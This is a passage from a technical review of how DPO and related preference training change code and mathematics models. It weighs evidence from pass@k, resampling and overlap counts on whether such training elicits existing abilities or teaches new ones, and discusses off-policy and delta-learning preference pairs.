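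DPO seems to have made correct programs more likely on problems where the base model hardly ever wrote one, which simple reweighting does not obviously predict. If training only made a model more likely to write the programs it already favoured, pass@1 could rise, but rare correct programs would become rarer and pass@100 would tend to fall. If we count a capability as already present only when the base model can solve the problem within 100 samples, some of DPO's effect would count as teaching.

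The results for the larger models fit elicitation better. On MBPP, DPO on pairs of passing and failing solutions raised pass@1 by 5.1 points for the smallest model and 10.4 for the largest. But with a hundred samples per problem, the two StarCoder models could solve 21 and 26 more problems after training, while the two Code Llama models could solve only 5 and 7 more. The 13-billion-parameter model had failed on 162 problems before training, so it had room to improve, but it mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve.

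### Chance and the limit of a hundred samples

Luck explains some of the differences at pass@100. The base StarCoder-3B model solved 100 HumanEval problems, but only 77 of those were also solved by all five of its tuned versions (two SFT models and three DPO models). Many problems are evidently near the limit of what these models can solve in a hundred tries.

Suppose there are 40 such problems, and the chances of solving them are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The number solved would then have a standard deviation of about 2.6 across runs, and the difference between two equally good models would have a standard deviation of about 3.7. The largest model's gain of two problems on HumanEval could easily be chance, but StarCoder-3B's gain of 15 probably isn't. The 23 wins are not independent, because three DPO models are compared with each base score. Still, DPO on passed/failed pairs won all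 eight of its comparisons, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if each were a coin toss.

A real gain at pass@100 could still be elicitation. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.5% to 1.5%, its chance of solving that problem at least once in 100 samples rises from 39% to 78%. With many such problems, pass@100 would rise steeply, even though the base model would have solved 99% of them given 1,000 samples per problem.

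### Did the test underrate the base models?

Using a temperature of 0.6 for every model may also have disadvantaged the base models. The best temperature for pass@100 varies between models. It was 0.8 for one small version of Codex, but *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) found that 0.8 was too high for a 2.7-billion-parameter model.

Other researchers have published higher scores for the same base models. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists the untuned CodeLlama-13B at 36.0% for pass@1 and 89.8% for pass@100 on HumanEval, both above the best DPO results in Gee and colleagues' experiment. It lists CodeLlama-7B at 33.5% for pass@1, also above the DPO result, and at 85.9% for pass@100, slightly below the DPO result. The gap is wider on MBPP. In *Code Llama* (2023), the model's developers report a pass@1 of about 48% and a pass@100 of 85% to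 87% for two untuned 13-billion-parameter versions. The best DPO models of that size in Gee and colleagues' experiment reached 34.1% and 70.6%.

These comparisons are inexact because prompts and sampling settings can differ. For example, Gee and colleagues used MBPP prompts without example tests, which makes some exercises ambiguous. But if an untuned model can do better than the tuned one under other conditions, the base scores in this experiment understate what it could do.

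Badly formed outputs are one likely reason. A base model may not stop when it has finished a function. In the programs that Gee and colleagues print, the base model sometimes adds code that runs a set of tests, and the SFT models add test calls or the description of another exercise. One SFT program waits for keyboard input. Depending on how researchers extract and run the programs, these additions can make a correct function fail. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) reports a HumanEval score of 3.0% for the same untuned CodeLlama-7B that scored 25.1% for Gee and colleagues and 33.5% in the survey. This range probably reflects the test procedure more than the model's ability to program.

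DPO seems to have corrected some of this in the larger models. On MBPP, the median length of CodeLlama-13B's working programs fell from 223 characters to between 116 and 126 after DPO, whereas SFT raised it to at least 348. The StarCoder models fit this explanation less well. Their working programs became slightly longer after DPO on passed/failed pairs, yet they had some of the largest gains at pass@100. However, the lengths cover only working programs, so DPO could still have repaired malformed programs that used to fail.

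The quick/slow pairs are further evidence that something other than correctness matters. Both programs in each pair pass the tests, so the preference contains no information about which programs are correct. Yet training CodeLlama-13B on these pairs raised its MBPP pass@1 to 33.5% and its pass@100 to 70.6%, about the same as training on passed/failed pairs. Slow programs tend to be longer, so the model may have learned generally to write short, simple code and stop when it was done. Passed/failed pairs had a clearer advantage on HumanEval, especially for the smaller models.

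Some of the programs that pass may also be wrong. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. The printed programs from the base model and the model trained on passed/failed pairs both remove the first two occurrences, which is correct only if the character appears no more than twice. MBPP has about three tests per problem, so mistakes like this can easily go unnoticed in testing and in the labels used for training.

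None of this rules out real generalisation. HumanEval differs from the training problems in source and format, and three of the four models gained more in pass@100 on HumanEval than on MBPP. Training on easier problems may have made the models less likely to choose a wrong index or forget an edge case, which would let them write some longer programs correctly.

### A changed solution

The programs printed for another MBPP exercise show how DPO can change a model's approach. The task is to check whether a list of integers contains duplicates. The base model's program uses two nested loops to compare each element with every later one, which takes 499,500 comparisons for a list of 1,000 different numbers. The model trained on quick/slow pairs writes a single line that converts the list to a set, which removes duplicates, and checks whether the length has changed. The model trained on passed/failed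 pairs uses the same method in a slightly longer program.

This algorithm is different and much faster for long lists. It is a standard Python trick, which the base model had almost certainly seen many times in pretraining. If even a few of the base model's hundred programs for this problem used a set, DPO changed only which solution the model usually gives. Gee and colleagues print only one program per model, so the example can't show whether DPO taught the model this solution or made it more common.

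Such large improvements were probably uncommon, or made little difference on the short inputs in the tests. Averaged over the four models, the best version of DPO reduced the median run time by about 6% on MBPP and 3% on HumanEval. CodeLlama-13B's HumanEval programs became 3% to 6% slower.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would begin with the problems that a tuned model solved in a hundred samples and its base model did not. Researchers would then draw new samples from both models, perhaps 10,000 per problem, because the base model may have been unlucky the first time. They would give both models the same worked examples in the prompt, keep only the first complete function from each output, and run stricter tests. They would choose the best temperature for each model separately, using other problems.

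If the base model matched the DPO model once its outputs were clean, DPO would mainly have fixed the format. If it did so only at a different temperature, the shared setting of 0.6 would have caused the gap. If it needed thousands of samples, DPO would have elicited rare solutions. But if the base model still failed while several DPO models from separate training runs succeeded regularly, real generalisation would be the best explanation, and the result would count as teaching even with a limit of 10,000 samples.

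Sampling on nearly this scale is feasible. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) typically draws 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, for four models and three benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of competition programming problems.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which fine-tunes a model on its own unfiltered code, provides a way to check whether the solutions themselves have changed. It represents the structure of each passing program as a tree, then counts the edits needed to turn one tree into another. For the duplicates exercise, this would help researchers separate the base model's nested-loop programs from those that use sets, and see whether the model already wrote both kinds before training.

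### Why pass@1 is not enough

Most later studies of preference optimisation for code report only pass@1, which can't distinguish elicitation from teaching. Suppose a model solves each of 50 problems in 40% of its attempts and never solves another 50, so its pass@1 is 20%. Training might raise its success rate on the first 50 to 60%, or it might leave that rate unchanged and enable the model to solve ten of the other problems every time. Pass@1 rises to 30% in both cases, but with many samples per problem, the first model still solves only 50 problems, while the second solves 60.

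Many of these studies also use greedy decoding, which gives only one program per problem. If a model assigns almost equal probability to a right and a wrong token at a crucial point, a tiny shift can change its score on that problem from 0 to 1.

Code-Optimise has given weaker results on other models. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025) applied it to 12 instruction-tuned code models in *AP2O-Coder*. HumanEval pass@1 rose for nine models and fell for three, and it changed by less than two points for ten of the 12. CodeLlama-13B gained 1.0 point, compared with 5.4 when Gee and colleagues started from the base model. We would expect smaller gains if much of the original improvement came from fixing the format, since instruction-tuned models usually stop in the right place already. However, these models have also had more training of other kinds, which may have left less to gain.

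Zhang, Xia and colleagues' own method sorts failed programs by type of error, such as syntax errors and wrong results, and trains on one type at a time. It raised CodeLlama-13B from 41.3% to 44.5%. One version of the method still beat the starting models at pass@5 and pass@10, but ten samples are far too few to show what a starting model can do.

A second attempt to repeat the experiment casts more doubt on the HumanEval gains. In *CodeDPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the Code-Optimise method to eight models and tested them with greedy decoding. MBPP scores rose for seven of the eight. HumanEval scores rose for only two, fell for four and stayed the same for two, so the gains showed little sign of generalising beyond the source of the training problems. However, the paper proposes a competing method, and greedy decoding may hide gains that appear in random samples.

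*CodeDPO* reports much larger gains for its own method, which raised the base version of DeepSeekCoder-6.7B from 47.6% to 59.8% on HumanEval. A separate model, DeepSeekCoder-v2, wrote all the programs and tests, although the paper calls the training data self-generated, so some of the gain may be distillation. With the 1.3-billion-parameter version, SFT on the chosen programs alone produced 7.5 of the 10.5 points that the full method gained. The ranking mattered too, since training on randomly chosen pairs lowered the score from 31.5% to 21.3%.

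### Which parts of a program change

Two studies examine the programs themselves to see what preference training could correct. In *Focused-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled programs from the model being trained and looked for pairs, one correct and one wrong, that begin and end the same way but differ in the middle. Given the shared beginning and the correct middle, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct finished the program successfully 90% of the time, compared with 3% when given the wrong middle. The model showed little preference between the two middles before training, but strongly preferred the correct one after DPO with extra weight on that section.

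This looks like a clear case of elicitation, because the model wrote both versions itself. The contrast between 90% and 3% is partly due to the selection, which favours pairs whose middle sections make the most difference. The model also wrote the tests that decided which programs were correct. On the 270 hardest LiveCodeBench problems, the score with greedy decoding rose from 3.4% to 4.8%. *Focused-DPO* describes this as a 43% relative improvement, but it amounts to about four problems, and pass@1 can't show whether the model could already solve them occasionally.

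In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) test each function in a program separately, so that training can reward the correct parts of a program that fails overall. This resembles the rewards for single steps that Li and Liu expect to help create new capabilities. The test results are good at locating faults. When the researchers replaced the functions that failed their tests with correct versions, 75% of the failing programs worked, compared with 33% when they replaced functions at random.

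The training data included outside help beyond the test results. A larger model divided a known solution into functions and the model being trained filled them in, so even its own programs followed a plan it was given. For the two Qwen models, the data also included complete reference solutions. The method raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct's LiveCodeBench score from 10.0% to 12.7%, while ordinary DPO raised it to 11.2%. The gains were mostly smaller on easier benchmarks. All the scores come from greedy decoding, so we cannot tell whether the model solved problems it could not solve before or became more reliable on ones it could already solve sometimes.

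### Working code and readable code

Sivapiran and Uddin compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models. They trained each version on pairs of its own solutions, using SFT followed by either DPO or a related method that imitates best-of-n sampling. Some pairs concerned functional requirements (whether the code works), and others concerned non-functional ones such as readability and style.

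On tests of working code, the base models gained an average of 28.8% relative to their starting scores, and the instruction-tuned models gained 4.9%. The base version of Llama 3 8B rose from 37.2% to 53.0% on HumanEval, and the SFT step accounted for 9.8 of those 15.8 points. The instruction-tuned version fell from 61.0% to 56.1%. Sivapiran and Uddin attribute the base models' larger gains to their ability to adapt more easily. But base models also have more formatting mistakes to correct, and after training, the base version of Llama 3 8B still scored lower than the instruction-tuned version had before it.

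GPT-3.5 judged the non-functional quality of the code and its explanations on a ten-point scale. DPO raised the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B's score from 5.4 to 6.5, even though similar training on working code had lowered its HumanEval score. Clearer code therefore need not mean a greater ability to solve problems. CodeLlama-7B had the largest relative gain among the code-specialised base models, at 75%, but its score only rose from 0.48 to 0.84, still close to the bottom of the scale. Sivapiran and Uddin report only pass@1 for working code, so their results don't show whether the untuned models could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

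## Testing the starting model again on the problems it newly solves

One way around the limits of pass@1 is to give the starting model more attempts at the newly solved problems. In *Progress or Regress?* (2024), Wu, Li and Liu took the problems that a model got right only after further training, including DPO, and gave the earlier model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. This is good evidence of elicitation in mathematics and weaker evidence in code. It is very little evidence in multiple-choice questions, because a model with that many attempts can easily guess the right answer.

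### A loop of sampling and DPO

Wu, Li and Liu used SFT to train three base models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) on the example solutions that come with a benchmark's training problems. Each SFT model then generated 50 answers to every training problem, with a temperature of 0.75 and top-p of 0.95. The researchers checked the answers automatically, paired right ones with wrong ones, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The new model generated the next 50 answers to each problem, and the cycle ran for up to four rounds of DPO. Each round used only problems whose 50 answers included at least one right and one wrong.

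They ran the loop separately on four benchmarks. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, each with five options. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH contains high-school competition problems, and MBPP, which Gee and colleagues also used, contains Python exercises. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the SFT model and the best of the later DPO models solved with greedy decoding.

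| Model | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.4 → 73.8 | 41.6 → 48.5 | 5.9 → 6.6 | 19.0 → 23.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.4 → 79.9 | 61.8 → 71.0 | 13.9 → 15.3 | 35.2 → 37.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4 → 79.0 | 66.4 → 71.0 | 15.3 → 15.7 | 44.2 → 46.4 |

Picking the best round by its test score slightly inflates these gains. Also, one of the paper's tables lists an SFT score of 11.6% for Mistral 7B on MATH, but the gains in its plots imply the 13.9% shown here.

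The researchers also tried repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers, and a version that alternated SFT with DPO. The best method depended on how often the SFT model's sampled answers were right. In all eight cases where more than half were right, the best method was one of the two that used DPO. In three of the four cases where fewer were right, repeated SFT was best. DPO therefore seems to work best on skills that a model already shows fairly often. The evidence is rough, though, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the share of right answers was measured on test problems or training problems.

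### Sixty-four more attempts

The improvement set is the test problems that the SFT model answers wrongly and a later model answers correctly under greedy decoding. Wu, Li and Liu sampled the SFT version of Mistral 7B between 2 and 64 times on each of these problems. For the DPO loop, judging by the range of the plots in the 2025 conference version, two samples were enough to solve roughly three quarters of the CommonsenseQA set, half of the GSM8K set, and 30% of the MATH and MBPP sets. With 64 samples, the SFT model solved nearly every problem in all four sets. A smaller GSM8K experiment that alternated SFT and DPO on Llama 2 70B gave a similar result.

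They conclude that this kind of training "hardly entails the acquisition of new problem-solving abilities" and mainly makes the model better at selecting correct answers from those it could already generate.

The SFT model's near-perfect score with 64 samples means that it must have had a success rate of at least a few per cent on most of the improvement set. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, but if it solves the problem only 1% of the time, that chance falls to 47%.

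One GSM8K problem in the paper shows such a change. A 300-gram bag of chips holds five servings of 250 calories each, and the question is how many grams someone can eat with 200 calories left for the day. The SFT model's greedy answer subtracts 200 from the 1,250 calories in the bag and gives 1,050 grams. But one of its sampled answers divides 200 by 1,250, gets 16% of the bag, and correctly gives 48 grams. After more rounds of DPO, the model's greedy answer uses the same calculation, so in this case training made a valid method the SFT model already had the usual one.

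### Lucky guesses

Someone who picks at random among five options has less than a one in a million chance of missing the right one in all 64 tries. Language models do not choose evenly between options, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong option could still fail. But the CommonsenseQA result shows only that the SFT model usually gave the right option a probability of at least a few per cent, which a model could do without knowing the answer.

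Using fewer samples doesn't solve the problem of lucky guesses. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32, because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by luck. But on a multiple-choice question with five options, 32 random guesses will include the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

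The reliability threshold that Dragoi and colleagues propose works better. On harder variants of their probability problems, the starting model beat its RLVR versions with many samples, but its score fell sharply once the threshold required even 2.5% of its outputs to be correct. For CommonsenseQA, the threshold would have to be well above 20%, the success rate of random guessing.

Guessing is a smaller problem in GSM8K and MATH, where there are many possible answers. But Wu, Li and Liu checked only final answers, so the SFT model and the later model may each have solved some problems in the improvement set through invalid reasoning.

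MBPP is the hardest of the four to pass by luck, because a program has to satisfy about three tests. The prompts included those tests, so the model could see the function's name and several expected outputs. This makes the exercises less ambiguous than in Gee and colleagues' experiment, but the model could also write a program that fits the examples without solving the general task. A larger problem is that Mistral 7B's near-perfect result on MBPP may rest on a small set of problems, since its gain of 1.8 points there is a net gain of nine problems out of 500.

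### A set full of borderline problems

The way problems are selected for the improvement set also favours a high score. Suppose training had no effect on ability and only reshuffled the greedy answers, so that we can treat each answer as a random draw. A problem with a 40% success rate would then have a 24% chance of being wrong before training and right afterwards, compared with about 1% for a problem with a 1% success rate. The set would consist mostly of problems that the SFT model already solved often, and the model would solve nearly all of them at least once in 64 samples.

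This bias inflates the percentage, but it could not hide a large amount of teaching. Mistral 7B's net gain on GSM8K was about 121 of the 1,319 test problems. If it had learned to solve most of these from nothing, those problems would all be in the improvement set, and the SFT model would have failed on them even with 64 samples. The SFT model's near-perfect score means there can be only a few such problems. The score excludes problems that the later model solves occasionally and the SFT model never solves, because a problem counts only if the later model solves it under greedy decoding.

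Testing on all the problems avoids this selection. In *DIVE*, a paper from the same laboratory, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) ran a similar loop on Mistral 7B for up to six rounds, adding an SFT term to the DPO loss. Accuracy with one sample rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and by 2 to 4 points on MATH, while the share of problems solved at least once in 50 samples stayed about the same. They also read this as a reordering of answers that the model could already give. The GSM8K result is not very informative because about 97% of the problems were solvable within 50 samples, leaving little room to improve. On MATH the figure was about 60%, which left much more room, but the model apparently made little progress on the unsolved problems.

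Gee and colleagues did find gains at pass@100, possibly because they applied DPO directly to base models. In the Mistral 7B experiments, SFT had already taught the model the task's format and trained it on thousands of worked solutions before anyone measured what it could do. The improvement-set test therefore measures what the later rounds added to an SFT model, and leaves open whether SFT taught the base model something new.

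### From word problems to algebra

To see whether the gains carried over to different problems, Wu, Li and Liu also tested the Mistral 7B models trained on GSM8K on the algebra problems in MATH. Repeated SFT and the alternating method made the models worse at algebra as the rounds went on. DPO made them better overall, so it had done more than favour particular answers to the training problems.

However, DPO widened the gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems. The researchers measured this gap as the difference between accuracy on level 1 and level 5, divided by accuracy on level 1. They conclude that DPO improved the model on simpler problems "at the expense of solving more complex ones". A wider gap alone doesn't establish this, because the gap can grow even when the model improves on both levels. For example, if accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on level 1 and from 5% to 6% on level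 5, the gap would grow from 87.5% to 88%.

Uneven gains could come from either elicitation or new learning. Elicitation should help most on easier problems, because it makes fairly likely solutions more likely, but a model that had learned a new algebraic technique might also apply it to easy problems first. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed to sample the SFT model many times on the algebra problems too, and they report only greedy accuracy there. Alternating SFT and DPO on GSM8K harmed transfer in the smaller model, but the 70-billion-parameter model improved on MATH after the same training. *Reversal Is Structural*, a later paper, argues that the losses from this kind of training are systematic, and proposes a training method to recover rare and deep mathematical skills.

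### Comparing which problems each model solves

A model can solve the same share of problems after training but gain some and lose others. Researchers can check for this by counting the problems that both models solve and those that only one solves. In an RLVR example from *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the starting model solved 238 of 377 competitive programming problems at least once, and a model trained on mathematics and code solved 228. Only the starting model solved 22 of the problems, and only the trained model solved 12, which gives the net loss of ten. The starting model had solved one of the lost problems in 375 of 1,024 samples, so that loss was not due to chance.

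Many differences between the problems a model solves before and after training arise by chance, because borderline problems can go either way from one run to the next. A count of the problems solved both times therefore needs a control that shows how much disagreement to expect without any training.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) evaluates the starting model eleven times on 60 AIME competition problems, with 128 samples per problem each time. It then treats one of these evaluations as if it came from a trained model and compares it with the others. On the paper's measure of how many previously unsolved problems gain at least two correct samples, the starting model scored 0.058 against itself. The paper also tests self-training, in which the model learns from its own answers and uses majority votes to pick the right ones. Self-training scored 0.048, so its apparent new successes were no more common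 than chance would produce. Distillation, which the paper includes for comparison, did make a difference on problems the starting model had never solved.

### Sequent-Prover

In *Sequent-Prover*, a study of logical reasoning, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) report overlap counts for models trained with DPO. They trained Qwen models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to use Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. To test a conclusion, the model writes the premises and the negation of the conclusion as constraints. If Z3 reports that these cannot all be true, the conclusion follows. The model can read Z3's response, correct its constraints and try again, for up to ten turns.

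The starting models were Qwen models that the paper calls base models, although they had already been fine-tuned and could hold conversations and call tools. The new training data came from a different model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash. The researchers used its successful attempts for SFT, then used DPO to train the Qwen models to prefer those attempts over its failed or poorly supported ones. Because DeepSeek generated the attempts, the DPO pairs were off-policy, unlike those in the Mistral experiments.

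The researchers tested each model on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.9. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO models both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO model alone solved another 25, and the SFT model alone another 8. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 220 comparisons, so DPO probably helped a little. But it may not have taught the model anything, since making it more reliable on problems the SFT model could already solve would have the same effect.

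The 4-billion-parameter starting model failed all four attempts on 215 problems. The SFT model solved 93.0% of these at least once, and the DPO model solved 95.8%, or about six more problems. These gains may not mean that training taught the models much, because a model that fails a problem four times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 53% on it.

Most of the improvement was in reliability. The starting model solved another 2,379 problems in one, two or three of its four attempts, and the DPO model solved 86.7% of these every time. Across the whole test, the share of problems solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%.

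Ganguly and colleagues also gave the starting model more attempts on a smaller set of 180 problems. The table shows the percentage solved at least once.

| Attempts | Starting model | Tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7 | 86.9 | 21.2 |
| 4 | 84.8 | 94.8 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 88.7 | 96.0 | 7.3 |
| 16 | 91.1 | 96.7 | 5.6 |

Most of the gap closes within 16 attempts, and it is still shrinking at that point. The remaining difference is about ten problems. Some of these may reflect new abilities, but failing a problem 16 times is still consistent with a success rate of up to 17%, so it would take hundreds of attempts to find out. Prompting the starting model to review and refine its own work also closed much of the gap. It then solved 92.8% of the problems within four attempts, more than it had in 16 ordinary ones.

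Guessing affects these numbers too. The paper attributes the starting models' high scores with four attempts to most of the tasks being multiple choice. On a true-or-false question, four random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. It is harder to explain by luck why the share of the 4-billion-parameter model's Z3 calls that ended in an error fell from 41.3% to 19.0% after SFT and DPO. In one example, the starting model spent all ten turns writing malformed constraints and never gave an answer, while the tuned model corrected its mistakes and finished in four turns. The small model may have partly learned how to write valid input for Z3 from DeepSeek's examples.

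If so, most of the learning probably happened during SFT. On five harder benchmarks, DPO raised the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts from 71.5% to only 71.8%, and the share solved in all four from 40.9% to 43.9%. When the researchers replaced DPO with more SFT, using the same amount of compute, the share solved in all four was 44.0%. DPO therefore made the model more reliable, but no more than further imitation of DeepSeek's successful attempts did.

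## Preference pairs written by other models, and the learning of facts

Off-policy pairs can introduce methods and facts that are new to the model being trained. They can affect the model through their content (what the chosen output contains) and their contrast (how the chosen output differs from the rejected one). A good contrast can improve the model even when the model could have written a better answer than the chosen one.

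### Content and contrast in the objective

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out the ideal DPO solution for pairs whose two outputs come from different sources. For a single prompt, let π_w(y) be the probability that the source of the chosen outputs writes y, and π_l(y) the same for the source of the rejected outputs. If the two sources write independently, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

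π_ref(y) × (π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β)

where π_ref is the starting model. An output gains probability if the chosen source writes it relatively more often than the rejected source does, even if both write it rarely.

Suppose the starting model uses the right method for a problem 50% of the time, the chosen source 30% and the rejected source 10%. With β = 1, the ideal solution uses the right method 79% of the time, more than any of the three models. SFT on the chosen outputs would lower the rate towards 30%.

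The same formula also allows preference optimisation to teach new capabilities. Suppose the chosen source writes a clever proof 10% of the time, while the starting model and the rejected source each write it once in a billion attempts. At β = 1, the ideal solution gives the proof a probability of 10%. Whenever the rejected outputs come from the starting model and β is 1, the ideal solution exactly copies the chosen source, which is distillation. Real training uses only one or a few outputs per prompt, so how close it gets to this ideal depends on how well the network generalises.

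### When other models' pairs help

In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Miao, Gao and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy pairs for code. They collected problems with unit tests from sites such as LeetCode and sampled eight programs per problem from an instruction-tuned model. For each problem, they paired one passing program with one failing program, which gave about 3,000 pairs. They trained CodeQwen1.5 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on their own pairs and, in separate runs, on each other's. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with greedy decoding. The "plus" benchmarks use the same kinds of problem with many more tests.

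| Model | Training pairs | MBPP | MBPP+ | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 | None | 78.3 | 66.7 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| CodeQwen1.5 | Its own | 80.4 | 68.8 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| CodeQwen1.5 | DeepSeek-Coder's | 79.9 | 68.3 | 86.0 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | None | 74.3 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Its own | 76.5 | 67.7 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | CodeQwen1.5's | 73.5 | 64.0 | 77.4 | 69.5 |

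After training on CodeQwen1.5's pairs, DeepSeek-Coder got worse on three of the four benchmarks and solved one more problem on HumanEval. These changes amount to a handful of problems per benchmark, so they are weak evidence of harm. But each model did better on all four benchmarks with its own pairs than with the other's. DeepSeek-Coder's pairs still helped CodeQwen1.5. Since CodeQwen1.5 is the stronger model and its pairs failed to help DeepSeek-Coder, having a better model write the pairs is evidently not enough.

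The contrast between passing and failing programs mattered too. SFT on each model's own passing programs lowered 9 of 12 scores across three models, whereas DPO on passing-failing pairs raised all 12.

Whether a stronger model's pairs help seems to depend partly on the starting model. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that Mistral-Base did better on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by another model, after training on pairs from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than after training on its own (on-policy) pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been instruction-tuned, did better with their own pairs. The task also matters. According to *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), on-policy pairs help mostly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, while the source of the pairs makes little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

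Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the chosen and rejected outputs separately. They started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which the Allen Institute made from a Llama base model, and used a reward model to rank five outputs per prompt. When the rejected output was always the worst of the five, replacing low-quality chosen outputs with the best ones raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When they kept the chosen outputs the same and varied only the gap in quality between chosen and rejected outputs, the score changed by at most 1.4 points. They conclude that the quality of the chosen output matters most. Better chosen outputs helped less in mathematics, raising the GSM8K score from 79.3% to 80.4%.

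### Learning from two weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality, or delta, between two outputs even if neither is better than what the model already writes.

They first tested this on a feature they could count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word in bold. The DPO model had learned to use more headings, without any limit at three. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

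They then applied the idea to general training, starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt, a small model wrote the chosen output and an even smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one. They assumed that the larger model's output was better, and GPT-4o agreed on 80.5% of pairs in their best dataset. For comparison, they used the original Tülu 3 preference data, in which much larger models wrote many of the outputs and GPT-4o chose between them. The table shows some of the benchmark scores and the average over all 11 benchmarks. PopQA tests factual recall, including many obscure facts.

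| Model | GSM8K | MATH | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 39.2 | 27.2 | 10.1 | 34.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.2 | 41.6 | 15.4 | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 77.7 | 63.1 | 15.7 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4 | 21.1 | 13.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.7 | 39.6 | 19.4 | 55.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT (starting model) | 76.0 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 57.2 |
| After DPO, Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 39.9 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
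| After DPO, Llama 3B over 1B | 81.5 | 40.9 | 30.3 | 61.1 |
| After DPO, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 | 42.6 | 31.7 | 63.4 |
| After DPO, original Tülu 3 pairs | 84.2 | 42.6 | 30.3 | 63.0 |

The best of the alternative datasets matched the original data on average. However, Qwen 3B scored slightly higher than the starting model on average and twice as high on MATH, so it was not really a weaker model. All three models that wrote chosen outputs beat the starting model on MATH, so the gains there could come from copying better solutions.

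The GSM8K result with the two smallest Qwen models is much harder to explain by copying. These models solved 66.2% and 39.2% of the problems, yet training on their pairs raised the starting model's score from 76.0% to 79.8%. The PopQA scores are also hard to explain by copying, because Qwen 3B answered only about half as many questions correctly as the starting model, but training on Qwen 3B's outputs still raised the starting model's recall by 2.1 points.

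Not every delta helps. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models. Results improved with the size of the delta until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale, then levelled off. The starting model got worse when the chosen outputs came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion one. This training made both the chosen and the rejected outputs less likely. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when even the rejected outputs are better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that pairs from the 7- and 3-billion-parameter versions of a search model did not improve a stronger one.

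These results may be compatible with those of Pan and colleagues. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen outputs mattered little once it reached the starting model's level, and the worst chosen outputs in Pan and colleagues' experiment may have been below that level. Pan and colleagues also relied mainly on a chat benchmark, where copying the style of a good answer probably helps more than it does in mathematics.

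### What the contrast provides

One explanation for delta learning is that the contrast favours skills the model already has. A weak model might finish a calculation, follow the instructions or check a step where a weaker one doesn't. The starting model can do all of these but doesn't always, and training could make it do them more often.

Geng and colleagues tested a case in which the chosen outputs contained nothing new to the model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own greedy answers to those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain fits elicitation, but it is only 0.4 points.

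Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found that the chosen answer need not be correct for preference training to improve a model's score. They trained Nemotron-8B, a post-trained reasoning model that they call the base model, on pairs of mathematics solutions written by a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. They tried all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers as the chosen and rejected solutions. Every combination improved the average mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including the one in which the chosen answer was incorrect and the rejected answer correct. The model can hardly have learned the right answers from those pairs. It may have learned something about how to write out its reasoning, although the differences are small enough that chance could account for some of them.

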